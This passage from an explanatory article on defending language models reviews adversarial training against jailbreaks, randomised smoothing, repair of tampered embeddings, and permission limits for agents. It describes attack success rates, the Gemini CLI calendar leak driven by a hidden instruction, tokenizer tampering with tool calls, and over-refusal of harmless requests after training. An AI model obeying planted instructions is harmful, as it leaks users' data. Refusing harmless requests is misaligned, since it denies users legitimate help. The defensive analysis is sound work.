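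plus a constant. The numbers s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values of the embedding table, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions, and s_min is the smallest. A larger training limit ε lowers the bound, which helps to explain why practice on altered embeddings protects against altered inputs. The bound also suggests keeping the singular values close together, so Fu and Wang added a penalty for spread. But the theory covers a simplified model that predicts numbers, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a chatbot.

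The penalty may not have produced the better win rates for Vicuna and Mistral. Fu and Wang also weighted the safety part of the training at 0.1 in the modified version and 0.5 in CAT, and the lower weight alone could preserve usefulness. Raising the weight of the penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect.

Another approach gives more weight to the examples a model handles worst. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) presents WARDEN, which weights each example in proportion to e^(L/T), where L is the example's loss and a lower T favours hard examples more strongly. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight at T = 1 and 55% at T = 10.

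On Mistral 7B, WARDEN reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44.1% to 20.6% when added to CAPO, and from 10% to just under 6% when added to CAT. On Llama 3 8B, one version reduced attack success from 6.25% to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of a set of harmless requests. The paper treats this drop in helpfulness as the main exception, but the drop was larger for Zephyr with CAPO, where the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5% while attack success fell from 22.6% to 12.1%. The researchers warn that concentrating on hard examples in the training data doesn't guarantee protection against very different attacks.

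A model's measured usefulness depends heavily on the test researchers use. In the WARDEN study, Mistral still answered all 40 harmless requests after CAT and lost less than a point on MMLU. Fu and Wang used a newer version of Mistral and different settings, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But a model can probably still do well on multiple-choice tests while writing much worse answers.

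Training can also alter numbers deeper inside the model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes this more efficient, but its experiments cover only classifiers, with open-ended answers left for later work.

### Stronger tests

A low success rate for one attack is weak evidence that a model is safe, because an attacker can try another. *MixAT* (2025) therefore counted the defence as having failed on a request if any of seven attacks worked. When Zephyr 7B had been trained with CAT, no single attack worked on more than 42.5% of requests, but at least one worked on 70%. *MixAT*'s own training method, which alters the embeddings of reworded requests as well as original ones, reduced that 70% to 15%. Both methods again caused over-refusal. Without either, the model answered 98.8% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the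 XSTest benchmark, compared with 74.0% after *MixAT* and 50.8% after CAT.

The same tests reversed an earlier finding. PAIR succeeded 42.5% of the time against the CAT model and 7.5% against R2D2, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues had reported 10% against CAT and 40% against R2D2. The two groups may have used different chat templates or attack settings. Whatever the cause, a ranking of defences based on one group's tests may not hold in another's.

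In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that the training data contains too few ways of asking for the same thing. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write requests that would plausibly lead to a given harmful answer. They generated 1,000 requests for each kind of harm, kept the 16 most effective and ran embedding training on those. They call this method distributional adversarial training (DAT).

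| Model | Training | GCG success | Success of generated requests | At least one of five attacks worked | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None added | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | *MixAT* with GCG | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None added | 92% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
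| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 9% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | *MixAT* with GCG | 5% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DAT | 5% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

Someone who tested CAT only with GCG would think it had nearly solved the problem. DAT did much better overall, but the most successful attack in the test came from the same kind of generator that produced DAT's training data, so the comparison favours it. (XSTest scores aren't comparable between this study and *MixAT*, since the original Llama 3 scored 98% there and 66% here.)

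The generated requests are correctly encoded text, so they test how the model handles malicious content rather than corrupted input. For altered embeddings, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) retested two models trained with circuit breaking. The method's developers had reported that embedding attacks succeeded against these models 15.7% and 9.6% of the time. The retest changed how the attack searched and generated several answers per attack, and the attack succeeded every time against both. According to the paper, this threat is mostly relevant to open-weight models.

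The size limit matters here too, because a model trained to withstand changes of 5% hasn't been trained on larger ones. In their first experiments on Llama 2, Yuan and colleagues changed one entry of each token's embedding by up to 3, or by up to 30 when they altered only the most dangerous words. Most of that range is probably well outside the limit.

### A majority vote among noisy copies

Adversarial training can show only that particular attacks failed. Randomised smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee, but for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. The software makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each and returns the label that most copies receive. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change shorter than R can alter the winning label, where

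R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The noise follows a bell curve, and σ is its standard deviation for each number in the input. The probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label is p₁, and p₂ is the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard bell-curve variable falls with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1,

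R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

R measures the length of the change across the whole input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 0.64 is enough to change one value by 0.64 or 100 values by 0.064 each.

With two labels, the proof uses the classifier that is easiest to fool among those that give 90% of noisy copies the winning label. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of length d lowers the winning label's share to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ turns a value back into a probability. The share is 75% at d = 0.3 and 50%, a tie, at d = 0.64.

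The software has to estimate p₁ from a sample. If 90 of 100 copies agree, the true probability could plausibly be as low as 0.84, which reduces R to about 0.5. More copies give a tighter estimate but take more computing.

Noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the correct label for 49% of pictures against changes of up to 0.5, and accuracy on unaltered pictures was 67%. For changes of up to 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%.

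The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. Moving all 4,096 entries of an embedding by 0.01, as in the earlier derivation, produces a change of length 64 × 0.01 = 0.64, which a radius of 0.64 would only just cover. But the noise typically moves each entry by around 0.5, about 50 times as much. The content of large photographs survives more noise than that of small ones. A token's embedding may not survive this much, since the gaps between neighbouring tokens in BERT-tiny are much smaller than the noise.

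### Why the guarantee doesn't cover free text

Voting only works if answers can match. Ten noisy copies of a photograph may all receive the label "cat", but ten noisy copies of a question will probably produce ten differently worded answers. A second model could label each answer "harmful" or "harmless", and the vote could be taken on those labels. The guarantee would then apply to the winning label rather than the wording of the answers. If the second model labelled the answers wrongly, the guaranteed label would be wrong too. The guarantee also wouldn't show that a harmless answer was correct.

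Voting on each token has a similar problem, because once two copies choose different words, they are continuing different sentences. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) describes a compromise that adds noise to embeddings and combines the copies' choices of token for an adjustable length at the start of the response. A broadly similar noise-based defence did little in the test by Saglam and Kalogerias described earlier.

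The mathematics is easier to apply to images because software can add Gaussian noise to pixels. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the guarantee to models that generate text about images. It leaves text prompts as an open problem because words have no direct equivalent of that noise.

Some defences scramble characters instead, which does little against a later change to the embeddings, because a majority vote can cancel random errors but not a change that most copies share. Suppose a tampered package alters the embedding of "bomb" whenever the word appears, and the defence changes each character with a probability of 10%. The word survives intact in 0.9⁴ = 66% of copies, so the package alters most of the copies that vote, all in the same way.

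### Replacing an altered vector with the nearest token

Text embeddings come from a fixed table, so software can try to repair an altered embedding by replacing it with the closest row. In the toy vocabulary, "deny" is (−0.9, 0.2), "ny" is (−0.1, 0.4) and "allow" is (0.8, 0.3).

| Altered embedding of "deny" | Distance from "deny" | Closest other token | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.7, 0.2) | 0.20 | "ny", 0.63 away | "deny" |
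| (−0.4, 0.2) | 0.50 | "ny", 0.36 away | "ny" |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 1.60 | "allow", 0.10 away | "allow" |

The repair always works if the change is shorter than half the distance to the nearest other token. For "deny" that distance is 0.82, so any change shorter than 0.41 is safe. A longer change can cross into another token's region, and the repair then selects the wrong token. In the last row, the repair gives the model a valid "allow" and removes the mismatch that would have revealed the tampering.

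It is therefore better to raise an alarm before repairing anything. If the service still has the original token numbers, it can look up the correct embeddings again and compare them instead of guessing the nearest token.

Neither method helps if the change comes after the check. The software could confirm that "deny" is (−0.9, 0.2), and tampered code could then add 0.5 to the first number before the numbers reach the next layer. The attack by Yuan and colleagues takes place at this point. File checks are more useful against it, since they can detect the added code before it runs.

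Images have no such table. Even a greyscale patch of two by two pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, has 256⁴ or about 4.3 billion possible versions, and a camera could produce any of them. A slightly altered patch is as valid as the original, so software can't restore the original by looking it up.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

In the Gemini CLI calendar leak, the model could read the calendar, send email to anyone and use both tools without asking the user. Removing any one of these abilities could have stopped the leak, even if the model still obeyed the hidden instruction. These limits don't depend on recognising the attack, so they work equally well against invisible characters, resized pictures and plain English.

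Narrow permissions are the simplest limit. An assistant that summarises a calendar doesn't need to send email, and one that sends email may only need to write to colleagues. In the administrator example, the operator could let the assistant lock only one account at a time, so a corrupted request couldn't lock out everybody. A separate program has to enforce this rule, because the model may ignore an instruction in its prompt.

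When a job needs broad powers, the software can ask a person to confirm sensitive actions. The request should show the action itself, such as the recipient and the attached data, not the model's description of it. In HiddenLayer's demonstrations, the tokenizer altered tool calls after the model had chosen them, so the software must also take the details from the final call. Confirmation can catch accidents too. A voice assistant that reads back a booking code before cancelling the booking gives the caller a chance to correct a misheard letter.

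People get used to approving requests, so asking for confirmation more often can make them less safe. In a hypothetical case, an agent asks 100 times a day and its user reads ten of the requests, which gives a malicious action a 90% chance of going through unread. If the agent asks only before it deletes something, spends money or sends data outside the company, it might ask five times a day, and a user who reads four of those requests reduces the chance to 20%. Users can also switch confirmation off, sometimes without meaning to, as with Zapier's standard set-up for Gemini CLI.

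A more thorough method is to keep untrusted material away from the model that uses tools. One model, which has no tools, reads a web page or an invoice. It sends a second model only specific facts in a fixed format, such as an amount and a date. The second model can act but never reads the original. An instruction hidden in the invoice could still falsify the amount, but it couldn't make the second model delete files. The format must be fixed because a free-text summary could carry the instruction to the second model.

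This separation prevents some legitimate work. If a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a colleague's email, the second model never receives those steps because they are in the untrusted material. The cost calculation by Raff and colleagues can help determine whether the protection is worthwhile. Suppose the separation causes an extra 10% of tasks to fail, stops 90% of attacks, and 1 in 1,000 tasks contains an attack that would otherwise succeed. The protection is then worthwhile if a successful attack costs more than about 111 times as much as a failed task. That is plausible for an agent with access to payments, but unlikely for one that only sorts newsletters.

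In an experiment with web agents, Zhao and colleagues measured a 4% rate of harmful actions for Gemini 3 Flash. At that rate, 1,000 attacks would lead to 40 harmful actions for permissions and user confirmation to stop. If permissions blocked three quarters of these and users rejected half of the rest, five would remain. These limits can't reduce the harm from a wrong answer in the same way, because a chatbot can give dangerous medical advice without using any tools.
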